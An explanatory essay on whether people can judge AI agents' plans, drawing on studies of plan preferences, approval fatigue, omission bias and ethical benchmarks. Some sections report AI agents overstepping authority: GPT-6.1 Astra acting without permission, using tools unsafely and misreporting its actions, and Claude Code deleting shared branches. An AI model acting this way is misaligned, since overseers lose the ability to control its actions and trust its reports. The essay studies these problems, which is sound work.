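Planorama's labels of which plan was more helpful are uncertain. Suppose one plan would lead 80% of people to the right answer and another 60%. If eight people try each, the worse plan will get at least as many right answers about a quarter of the time. The labels also take speed into account, which helps, but some must still be wrong. Wrong labels pull every figure in the table towards 50%, so people may judge plans somewhat better than the figures suggest.

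Comparing users who got their preferred plan with users who didn't avoids much of this problem, because it pools attempts across many plans. But getting the preferred plan would also make little difference if the two plans in a pair were usually about equally good. The researchers report a clear gap between the better and worse plans, though they sorted the plans by the same results they then compared, so some gap was bound to appear.

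The choices may also have been unusually hard, because the researchers had checked the plans for quality and the same model wrote both plans in each pair. Reviewers often have to tell a sensible plan from a hopeless one, such as a plan for the clinic to phone patients at three in the morning, and people may be much better at that.

The tasks took at most three minutes and had one right answer. The clinic's plan runs for thirty days and can partly succeed, for example by recovering half the money. The manager also has to predict what an agent and several hundred patients will do, whereas most of Planorama's users were predicting their own performance. But she has ten years of experience with late payers, and none of the users had practised for years on questions like these. The study can't show which difference matters more.

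The agent, the models that wrote the plans and many of the reward models date from 2024, and newer ones may give different results. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that other models might agree better with what helps people. They chose maths and trivia because the answers are easy to check. The user study alone cost $4,000, so they couldn't afford to test other areas such as coding.

### Experts and longer plans

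Research ideas are a useful comparison, because they are plans for weeks or months of work and the people judging them are specialists.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers from relevant fields which of two ideas for improving language models had scored better on a set of tests. Five researchers judged each pair of ideas, and each spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the 45 pairs, about the same as guessing.

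Counting only the best-scoring expert on each topic raised this to 60.0%. But Wen and colleagues picked those experts using the same 45 pairs, which inflates their score. If five people each guessed on nine pairs by tossing a coin, the best of them would get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is no evidence that some of the experts could predict well.

The experts often chose the worse idea when it had the more complicated mathematics. Planorama's users favoured brevity instead, so a developer can't correct for one general bias and expect the rest of the judgement to be sound. The 45 pairs were also a difficult selection, and with so small a sample, the true accuracy could be well above or below one half.

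Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, went further and had the plans carried out. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Experts scored every idea beforehand, and experts then scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or the model had written the idea.

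The first scores barely predicted which ideas would turn out to be effective. One reviewer of an idea had admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." The correlation between predicted and final effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With so few projects, the true figures could be much higher or lower. The final scores are also human judgements, but based on actual results.

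The experts also overrated the AI's ideas as a group. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas' average effectiveness score fell from 6.0 to 4.1 after people tried them, while the average for human ideas stayed at about 4.8. This matters for plan feedback because raters are judging plans that an AI wrote.

Some of the AI's proposals were too ambitious to carry out easily. One called for native speakers to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer had said could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human checking. Another proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist. But excluding the six ideas that were tested without their planned human judges didn't change the overall result, so overambitious testing explains only a little of the drop. Reviewers of the finished work also noticed problems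 that hardly anyone had raised beforehand, such as high computing requirements and missing comparisons with other methods.

### Plans that a reader can check

People judge plans better when they have all the information they need. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that uses two grippers to carry balls between rooms. The instructions specified where each ball started, where it had to end up and what the robot could do.

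Each person judged two plans by GPT-4o, one correct and one incorrect, before seeing whether they worked. On average they got 1.52 out of 2 right, or 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 1.76 out of 2 on plans by a conventional planning program, but those plans were always correct, so anyone who accepted every plan would have scored 2.

A careful reader can follow the robot through each step and notice when it tries to leave a room it isn't in. The outcome doesn't depend on search tools or patients' moods. Participants also had to decide only whether a plan worked, not which of two working plans was better. The study was small, with each person judging two plans per planner, but it suggests that Planorama's result doesn't apply to every kind of plan.

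The manager can check parts of the clinic's plan in the same way. If a patient accepts the instalment offer in step three and agrees to pay over six months, step five still sends the account to debt collectors after thirty days, even if the patient is paying as agreed. She can spot this by following one patient through the steps, which takes no skill at prediction. But she can't learn this way whether a final notice brings in more money than a reminder.

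### Learning from past results

People may miss clues in a plan's text. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of research ideas whose results were known. With a tool for finding related papers, the trained model predicted the better idea in 64.4% of the 45 pairs that experts had struggled to judge, and in 77% of a larger set of 1,585. It used descriptions of the ideas and older papers, without running any experiments. Models without this training, including the original GPT-4.1, did about as well as guessing.

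The model's advantage therefore came from training on outcomes, whereas a reward model trained on preferences can learn people's mistakes as well as their good judgment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar finding from 11,488 pairs of ideas with measured results. Fairly small models trained on such pairs predicted the better idea more accurately than much larger general-purpose models.

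Without such training, newer models still seem to have the problem. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed 415 small experiments based on recent research papers. The models forecast whether each experiment would reach a target they had set, and ranked the experiments in groups of five. Separate agents then tried to run every experiment, regardless of rank.

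The forecasts were better than assuming the average success rate. A model's top choice also matched the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick, but there was no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. Three language models judged which experiments were valuable, so this comparison partly tests whether models agree with one another.

Kanke also found that whether a plan "worked" could depend on the target its author had set. For one paper, four sets of proposals included a test of the same idea, and reviewers thought that all four results supported it. Three of the tests met their target of 5 percentage points, while the fourth missed its target of 8. The clinic would have the same difficulty if one manager wanted to recover half the overdue money and another wanted three quarters, because they could expect the plan to recover the same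 amount and still disagree about whether it will work.

Trying out a small part of a plan gives information that reading it can't. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent a model that predicted which of its candidate solutions were worth running in full. On a set of machine-learning tasks, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when the model only read the plans, the code and earlier solutions, and to 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments. The gains are modest and the tasks are very different from debt collection, but the clinic could run a similar test by sending each letter to twenty people before choosing one for everybody.

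### What preferences are still good for

Balepur and colleagues want developers to train systems on how well people actually do with plans, while still taking preferences into account. A system trained only on results could become paternalistic and disregard what users like. They think a plan can be both helpful and suited to the user's preferences.

People may also value things that measures of accuracy and speed leave out. *Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant* (2025) notes that programmers often like working with an AI assistant because it takes less mental effort, even though it doesn't always make them more efficient. *AppLooper* (2026) describes HULA, a system in which software engineers refine a coding agent's plans. The engineers felt it reduced their effort on some simple tasks, but they still had concerns about the code's quality. They were well placed to judge what the work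 was like, but their impressions are weak evidence about whether the plans they approved led to better software.

Enjoyment is much of the point of a holiday, and some travel-planning systems separate what people like from what is possible. *TripScore* (2025) first checks a plan for problems such as visits outside opening hours. A plan that fails can't outscore one that passes, however well it suits the traveller. *From Feasibility to Desirability* (2026) uses fixed rules to make sure there is enough time to travel between places, and uses people's choices between whole itineraries to learn which ones they would enjoy.

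The clinic can only partly separate the two. Software could check that the plan never refers patients to debt collectors if they are keeping up with instalments, and the manager can decide how polite the letters should be. But she cannot use any rule to predict how many patients will pay. If she picks the letter she likes best, an agent that learns from her choice will learn which letters she likes.

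## What does a user's approval of a plan tell the agent?

To rate or compare plans, a person has to form some opinion of them. To approve one, she only has to click. The clinic's manager might click "approve" on the postcode plan for any of these reasons:

- She followed a few patients through all five steps and agrees with the whole plan, postcodes included.
- The agent's last plan worked well, so she trusts this one and reads only the opening line.
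- A patient is waiting at the desk and she wants the window off her screen.
- She read every step and saw nothing wrong.

The manager has agreed to the use of postcodes only if she considered and accepted it. But her click looks the same in the agent's records whatever her reason for approving. A developer who trains on approvals will typically count each approval as 1 and each rejection as 0, then train a reward model to predict the chance of approval. Suppose the manager approves four plans that sort patients by postcode, one for each reason. The reward model learns to predict, correctly, that she approves such plans. Reinforcement learning then uses that prediction as a measure of how good the plans are, so the agent learns to write more of them.

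Collecting more approvals doesn't fix this, because a thousand hurried approvals are only more evidence that people in a hurry approve plans. The manager is also more likely to skim some plans than others, such as a long one or one that resembles last month's, so an agent trained on her approvals may learn to write plans that people approve without reading closely. The developer could record how long she had the plan open, but she might have spent five minutes reading it carefully or talking on the phone.

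### Editing plans and approving actions

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied what people do when an agent shows them a plan and then carries it out. They recruited 347 people online to use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, and analysed the results of 248 after excluding those who failed attention checks and four who produced unusually poor plans. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model when the study came out. In a pilot, nine people judged how risky it would be to rely on an AI assistant for each candidate task, and the researchers chose three from the riskier half and three from the safer half.

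The researchers divided the participants into four groups. Two groups could add, delete, rewrite or split the plan's steps before the agent started, and the other two could not change the plan. Within each pair, one group let the agent run by itself, while the other checked its actions one at a time and could approve each action, comment on it or specify a different one. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They earned a 5p bonus for every high-quality plan and every correct result, which gave them some reason to pay attention.

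The table shows what was wrong with each plan and what happened. The researchers scored plans from 1 to 5. The ranges cover the two groups that could edit plans. The last column compares the group that left everything to the agent with the group that edited plans and also checked actions.

| Task and perceived risk | The agent's plan | Plan score: unedited / edited | Correct results: agent alone / user involved throughout |
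|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (high) | Puts both exchanges in one step, so the agent makes only one | 2.0 / 2.3–2.4 | 0% / 13% |
| Credit card repayment (high) | Leaves out looking up the full card number | 3.0 / 2.9 | 78% / 75% |
| Television repair (high) | Ends with a step that none of the agent's tools can do | 3.0 / 2.7–2.9 | 44% / 52% |
| Weekday alarms (low) | Correct | 5.0 / 4.3–4.8 | 95% / 82% |
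| Return flights (low) | Correct | 5.0 / 4.6–4.8 | 98% / 90% |
| A week in Japan (low) | Correct | 5.0 / 4.6–4.7 | 6% / 22% |

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. But editing clearly improved only the currency plan, and most people still missed the fault in it. Editing made the repair plan worse, as well as all three plans that had been correct. Among people who edited the alarm plan and then let the agent run, the success rate was 75%, compared with 95% for people who left it unchanged.

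Part of the explanation may be that participants deleted too much. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. A plan lost marks if it lacked a detail the agent needed, but some participants complained that the plans were too detailed. A person who simplifies a plan for her own benefit can easily remove a detail the agent needs.

Checking actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the agent carried it out badly. The success rate rose from 6% to 23% for people who checked actions but couldn't edit the plan. Most of them still ended up with a wrong result, although they could have stopped each action. Across all six tasks, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, with no reliable difference between them. People who took part in planning or execution found the work more demanding and felt less confident about the stage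 they had worked on.

### Trust in good and bad plans

People's trust in a plan was "calibrated" about half the time, whether or not they could edit it. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan that had full marks or distrusted one that didn't. They had expected editing to make people look at a plan more critically and so trust it more appropriately.

The breakdown by task is worse than that average suggests. He and colleagues' figures imply that 87% of the people who couldn't edit plans trusted the faulty ones, the same share as trusted the correct ones. Trust was more closely related to how risky a task felt (a correlation of −0.29) than to how good the plan was (0.06). One participant found the planning "really challenging" and "mostly left the default plans" because they looked fine.

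This result has limits. All three high-risk tasks had faulty plans and all three low-risk tasks had correct ones, so the study can't show whether people read more carefully when more is at stake. The fault in the currency plan came from a quirk of the software, which accepted only one action per main step. A tutorial explained this rule, but it is easy to forget.

A plan's score was also a poor guide to whether it worked. The "faulty" repayment plan gave a correct result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone, and the "correct" plan for Japan gave one 6% of the time. Someone who trusted the repayment plan and doubted the Japan plan would be counted wrong on both, even though they predicted both results well.

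Newer agents should make fewer of these mistakes. That could make approval safer, or it could make people less watchful, since a user who has seen fifty good plans has less reason to read the next one closely.

### How often people approve

The numbers are much larger for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

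A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful user will approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 are sensible. To test whether people notice the bad ones, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was usually detectable.

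Anthropic published these results to promote that automated check, which now replaces most permission requests by default. The testers also worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have guessed that approving was safe. A developer might well be more careful with a command that would delete her own files. But habit would explain the drop over a session, and real users see far more than fifty requests.

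Experience changes how people supervise an agent as well as how often they say yes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

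Anthropic's interpretation, which fits both trends, is that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. But people who distrust the agent may also give up on it long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed. An experienced user who has turned off permission requests has to interrupt to object, whereas a beginner can refuse the next request, so the higher interruption rate is weaker evidence of close supervision than it first appears.

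### Why a rejection is usually more informative

What an approval shows about a plan depends on how often the user approves good plans compared with bad ones. Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

odds that the plan is good, after approval = odds before × P(approve if good) / P(approve if bad)

If a user approves all good plans and no bad ones, her approval proves that a plan is good, even if she approves 97% of all the plans she sees. If she approves good and bad plans equally often, her approval is no evidence of whether a plan is good. This was roughly the case in *Plan-Then-Execute*, where 87% of users trusted the plan whether it was good or bad, so a refusal would have been equally uninformative.

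Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate for permission requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 22 of them are dangerous. If the user is as observant as the testers, she refuses 3 of the dangerous ones and approves the other 19. If she approves 97% of all requests, she approves 970, so about 2.0% of her approvals are for something dangerous. That is barely lower than the 2.2% of all requests that are dangerous, so her approval says little about whether a request is safe. Of the 30 requests she refuses, 3 are dangerous, or 10%. A refused request is therefore between four and five times as likely to be dangerous as a request overall, though most of the requests she refuses are harmless.

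The 22 is invented, and the other numbers combine ordinary users with paid testers, so this shows only the rough size of the effect. The same imbalance affects training. A reward model that predicted a 97% chance of approval for every request would be right 97% of the time without having learned anything about the requests. Under the logarithmic penalty that developers use for comparisons, it would be penalized about 0.03 for each approval and 3.5 for each rejection, so a single rejection would change the model far more than a single approval.

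A rejection also takes more effort, since the user has to stop the work and usually explain what she wants instead, so she is less likely to do it out of habit. But people also stop agents for reasons other than a bad plan. When Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. A developer who counted every interruption as a mark against the plan would penalise the agent even when the user had simply changed the requirements.

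Approval of a whole plan probably means more than approval of a single command. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan comes up once at a natural pause, while commands come up dozens of times in the middle of the work. Some of the plan rejections may be requests for changes, because a user who wants to change one step has to reject the whole plan. Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejected plans were worse than the approved ones, and Planorama's users, who thought about plans enough to choose between them, still did little better than guessing.

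### An approval covers only what the plan says

Suppose the manager approves step five, "pass the accounts still unpaid to a debt-collection agency". She expects the agent to choose the agency the clinic has always used and to send it only each patient's name, address and balance. The agent follows the step as written, but it picks the agency with the highest advertised recovery rate and sends it each patient's full record, including treatments.

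A vague step leaves the agent to fill in the details, and the manager's approval seems to cover whatever it chooses. Anthropic's account of auto mode includes real examples from an incident log. One user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a piece of software). The agent deleted branches from the shared online copy, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

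Working out what a person has consented to is hard even for software built to do it. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. The clinic's agent could make the same mistake. If the manager approved a final notice for a patient who had ignored three reminders, the agent could treat that as permission to send one to everybody.

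An agent can also depart from a step that is clear. Under the plan for the Japan trip in *Plan-Then-Execute*, the agent was supposed to show the user the possible routes and ask them to choose one. When it ran automatically, the agent chose a route itself, even though a user who approved the plan had approved being asked. The route it chose usually didn't match the request.

Bansal and colleagues point out that the same agent may act differently from one run to the next, partly because its underlying model involves chance and partly because its surroundings change as it works. An agent that carried out a plan well in March may therefore not do so in April.

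More capable agents don't necessarily keep closer to what people have authorised. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also sometimes did not accurately report what it had done.

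This is difficult partly because OpenAI also wants its agents to persist. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at avoiding "model laziness", where an AI stops before finishing a task. An agent that pushes past obstacles will sometimes push past one that a person put there on purpose. If the clinic's agent can't find a patient's email address in the billing system, a persistent agent might look for it in the medical notes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026.

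The news reports don't say how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, or whether the tests involved plans that a user had approved. They show that one of the most advanced models of 2026 could exceed its authority, but not that agents often depart from approved plans.

Inaccurate accounts of an agent's actions are a particular problem for anyone who relies on approval. If an agent departs from its plan but reports having followed it, the manager has no reason to object. Her approval also goes into the training data alongside actions she never saw, so a developer who rewards the whole run because the manager approved the plan will reinforce the departures too.

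### What review still adds

Review is still useful, because the person reading a plan often knows something that the agent can't find out. The clinic's manager, for example, might know that one family on the list has just been bereaved, which no billing system records. In Anthropic's data on interruptions, the most common reason for stopping the agent, at 32%, was to correct it or give it missing technical context. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, and a user who thinks she is correcting a mistake can be wrong. Still, it would be surprising if most of these corrections were useless, since users generally know their own projects.

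*Plan-Then-Execute* supports the same point on a small scale. The agent working alone never completed both currency exchanges. The only successes came from people who could edit the plan, although participants rarely found the fault.

An agent can also make a user's answer more meaningful by offering a choice between approaches instead of asking for approval. Offering such a choice was the most common reason Claude Code stopped on its own, accounting for 35% of those stops, while 11% were to ask for approval or confirmation. A user who has to choose between a plain reminder for everybody and different letters for different patients learns that there is a decision to make. She may still choose carelessly, but the agent at least learns which option she preferred. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. That is encouraging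 if it asked at the right moments, but Anthropic says it can't be sure that it did.

Another approach is to ask less often. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system in which developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before taking an always irreversible action, such as uploading a file, but not before a never irreversible one, such as scrolling down a page. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. If frequent requests make people stop paying attention, asking less often should lead them to think more about each request.

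For the clinic, this would work well for sending letters and passing accounts to the debt collectors. But ranking patients by postcode changes only the agent's own working list, which it can redo at any time. A system that asks for approval only before irreversible actions would run step two without asking, so the manager would still need to see the plan.

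## Can people tell whether a plan is ethical?

A manager can read the whole postcode plan and approve it in good conscience because nothing in it sounds wrong. But to judge whether the plan is ethical, she has to consider several things it doesn't mention.

| What to judge | What it means for the clinic's plan |
|---|---|
| The goal | Patients owe the money, so asking for it is legitimate, unless some of the bills are wrong |
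| The means | The agent guesses who will pay from where they live, and uses a seven-day deadline as pressure |
| Side effects | Some patients may put off treatment because they are ashamed of owing money |
| Risks | A mistaken bill could end up with a debt collector |
| Consent | Patients gave their addresses so the clinic could write to them, not so it could guess how well off they are |
| Fairness | Two patients with the same debt and the same payment history get different letters |
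| Absent people | A patient's children may go without something so that she can meet the deadline |

People disagree about whether a good answer in one row can make up for a bad answer in another, but raters can weigh consent against other concerns only if they think about it in the first place.

### Why the postcode step looks harmless

Sorting a list is routine office work, and step two doesn't mention anyone getting hurt. Readers can see the harm only if they combine it with step three and with a fact that neither step contains, which is where the patients live. The same plan could be written to state its effect: "Patients from poorer streets get a final notice, while patients from richer streets who owe the same amount can pay in instalments." Many people who would approve the original wording would probably object to this version.

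The ranking can be unfair to individuals even if postcodes predict who pays. Suppose 200 patients owe money, 100 from a poorer district and 100 from a wealthier one. After a friendly reminder, 60 of the poorer patients and 80 of the wealthier ones would pay. The agent ranks the wealthier district first, so all the poorer patients get the final notice, including the 60 who would have paid after a reminder. The friendly letter goes to all the wealthier patients, including the 20 who will ignore it. The agent has misjudged 80 people, compared with 60 if it had assumed that everyone would pay after a reminder.

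### Facts, biases and values

Suppose the manager approves step two and a debt adviser rejects it. There are three quite different explanations for this.

The manager may not know that the ranking sorts patients by wealth, or that the people who most need instalments won't be offered them. If so, she may change her mind as soon as someone tells her. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV, a Google DeepMind benchmark that asks whether instructions to robots and people are safe and desirable. To make some questions harder, a language model adds a detail that should reverse the right answer. In one question, a person on a riding mower has to choose between mowing across a steep, slippery slope and mowing up and down it. The harder version adds that the mower has roll-over protection, good traction and a known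 fault, which can change the safer choice without changing anyone's values.

A rater who knows the facts may still be biased, meaning she is swayed by something she herself would call irrelevant, such as whether last month's plan happened to work.

Or the two may disagree about morality. The manager may think that a business can use any accurate predictor, while the adviser thinks that nobody should get a harsher letter because of what their neighbours do. Sermanet and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they had a model on a video call check users' instructions against a written list of rules. The model flagged cutting an egg as a violation of a rule against harming living things. The researchers don't count this as a mistake, because people disagree about using animals for food.

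A judgement of a plan depends partly on what the rater expects to happen, so more information helps when raters lack facts. It may not reduce a moral disagreement about how much each consequence matters or whether some means are wrong whatever the consequences. If the clinic ran a trial and found that postcodes didn't help to predict payment, the manager and the adviser would probably both reject step two. But if the trial found that the ranking brought in a fifth more money, the manager would become more confident and the adviser might not change their view at all, so the two would disagree more than before.

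The clinic can find out which problem it has by asking each rater what finding would change their mind. If the adviser can't name one, further trials won't settle the matter, and the clinic has to decide whose judgement should count.

### Harm by acting and harm by doing nothing

Many people judge a harmful act more severely than a harmful failure to act, even when the intention and the result are the same. Psychologists call this omission bias.

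In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player about to play a professional in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper and that his opponent is allergic to it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it himself and John, who wants him to be ill, says nothing. The students read the endings side by side and rated John's morality in each, from 0 (not immoral) to −100.

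Of the 57 students, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less bad than his recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or says nothing, and 39 students (68%) rated the silence as less bad than the lie. Among students who rated the two differently in either story, the average gap was about 28 points. Many explained that John had not caused the illness by staying silent.

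People might sensibly judge harmful acts to be worse than failures to act because those who act usually mean to do harm more than those who don't. To rule out this explanation, the researchers gave 36 people a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it. Nearly everyone agreed that John's intention was the same either way. Of the 35 who said this about John or about the witness in the other story, 12 still judged the act worse in at least one story. That share was smaller than before, but the researchers had also changed how they asked the question.

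Spranca and colleagues call this a bias because they think the difference between acting and not acting has no moral weight when intentions and consequences are the same. They acknowledge that some philosophers disagree. Someone who has thought hard about it and still believes lying is worse than staying silent isn't obviously mistaken, so these stories may partly measure moral disagreement.

The pattern in one of their medical experiments is harder to defend. Forty-eight people rated two options for patients with an infection, one with a 20% risk of brain damage and the other with a 15% risk. They favoured doing nothing in 13% of the comparisons where it was the riskier option, but favoured treatment in only 2% of those where treatment was riskier. Most people chose the safer option both times, but when they didn't, they usually erred towards inaction.

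Critics wondered whether the effect depended on showing people both versions together. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 people, each of whom read only one ending per story. Those who read about the act still rated it as more immoral, by slightly under half a standard deviation (d = 0.45 to 0.47). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read about the act would give a harsher rating than a random person who read the other ending about 63 times in 100. Participants also thought the acts were more intentional, so part of the gap may come from what they assumed about motives.

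The effect is also stronger for bad results than for good ones. Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that people always judged an act more harshly than an omission when both led to the worse of two outcomes, but the difference shrank or reversed when they led to the better one. Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases*, found that people preferred inaction even when it would lead to change, so the preference isn't just for the status quo.

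A plan is a list of actions, which makes omissions even easier to overlook. The manager can question whether "final notice" is too harsh, but she is less likely to notice that the plan never offers instalments to patients in the bottom half. For someone who can't pay at once, that omission may do more harm than the wording of the letter.

Omission bias could also distort a choice between plans. Suppose one plan checks each bill with the patient's insurer before sending it, which carries a small risk of revealing private information. Another plan sends the bills unchecked, so more patients are asked for money they don't owe. A rater who objects more to harmful acts than to harmful omissions might choose the second plan, and an agent trained on many such choices could learn to leave out checks. This is a guess, because the people in these experiments judged characters in stories and medical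 choices, not an agent's plans. A direct test would give raters pairs of plans that lead to the same harm, one through an action and the other through a missing check.

### Judging a decision by its result

People tend to rate a decision as worse when it turns out badly, even if the cause was bad luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a surgeon operates on a man of 55 with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the surgeon's decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, though the surgeon had the same information in both versions.

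Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated decisions that turned out well 0.70 higher on average. The successful version got the higher rating 44% of the time and the failed version 9%. The two ratings were equal the rest of the time, partly because many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, removed this problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The result had a large effect on how people judged the decision, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said that the result shouldn't count were influenced by it, by an estimated 0.64 standard deviations, though the true figure for this group could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

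Participants in both studies judged whether a decision was good, not whether it was moral. For the tennis and witness stories, the 57 students made moral judgements. Nine rated the same behaviour as worse when the intended harm occurred, and one did the opposite. The students saw the endings next to each other, which made it easy to be consistent, so the effect might be larger among people who see only one ending.

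A rater who judges a plan in advance can't be swayed by its result, but may be swayed by the result of an earlier plan. If last month's postcode plan brought in £9,000 and nobody complained, the manager will probably be more lenient about this month's. Some leniency is reasonable because the £9,000 is evidence that the plan works, but neither the money nor the lack of complaints is evidence that it is fair. These experiments didn't test whether a past success improves ethical ratings of the next plan, because participants knew the result of the decision they were rating. The experiments also don't show that developers should always hide results from raters, since a result can reveal a harm that nobody foresaw.

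### Different standards for machines

People may also judge the same choice differently depending on whether a person or a machine makes it. Scheutz and Malle describe a test of this that they and their colleagues based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it, which will kill one person instead. In their version, either a human or a robot makes the decision. Across two online experiments, the 316 participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so.

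Later work suggests that people may apply the same rule to humans and machines but blame them differently. In *AI in the Sky*, participants judged a human drone pilot and two artificial agents facing a dilemma over a lethal strike. More than 80% said each agent should launch the missile, but the pattern of blame after the decision differed between the human and the machines. The researchers think this is because people less readily see an artificial agent as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that could justify what it did.

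If raters expect machines to care mainly about totals, they may accept a postcode ranking from an agent that they would find callous from a receptionist. The effect could also be the opposite if people expect a machine to have no prejudices and are shocked when it treats poorer patients worse. The drone study gives some reason to think that who wrote the plan would affect answers about whether the agent should carry it out less than answers about how much blame the agent would deserve. However, these dilemmas involve deliberately killing people, which is very different from sending a debt letter. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing the clinic's plan to two groups of raters, telling one that an agent wrote it and the other that the receptionist did.

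Even if people clearly judged agents more strictly than humans, that wouldn't necessarily be a bias. A receptionist who misjudges a patient sends one unfair letter, but an agent with a bad rule can send hundreds in a morning, and that alone can be a good reason to be stricter with the agent.

### When people judge robots' and agents' plans

Researchers who test whether AI systems make acceptable choices usually get their reference answers from people. ASIMOV is one of the larger tests of this kind.

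Sermanet and colleagues used AI models to write three sets of questions. For the first, the models edited photographs of homes and offices to add something dangerous, such as a small child next to a robot, and then wrote instructions that the robot might receive. For the second, they turned reports of injuries treated in American hospitals into everyday situations, such as a caretaker who has just mopped a school corridor and could either put out warning signs or leave. For the third, they wrote moral dilemmas. People then voted on which answer was right.

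The evaluation sets contain 2,273 instructions or actions and 1,140 human labels. Of these labels, 789 belong to one set of pictures, 163 concern injuries and 188 concern dilemmas. With no list of rules to follow, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 83.6% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

A vote produces a clear answer even when the voters are divided. If 51 of 100 people call an instruction undesirable, it can get the same label as one that all 100 reject. This does little harm when the question is about warning signs on a wet floor, but for the postcode step the label could hide people's disagreement, which is the most important fact about their judgements. Sermanet and colleagues say that desirability is subjective and that the voters should represent the people a robot will work among.

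Agreement can also be high because the cases are easy. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet and Majumdar, 2025) compares decisions by robots and AIs in 824 works of science fiction with answers that people voted for. Models with a written list of rules agreed with people 95.8% of the time, while the fictional machines' own decisions agreed only 21.2% of the time. A story in which a machine turns on its crew needs a decision that the audience will recognise as wrong, so that decision is easier to judge than step two of the clinic's plan.

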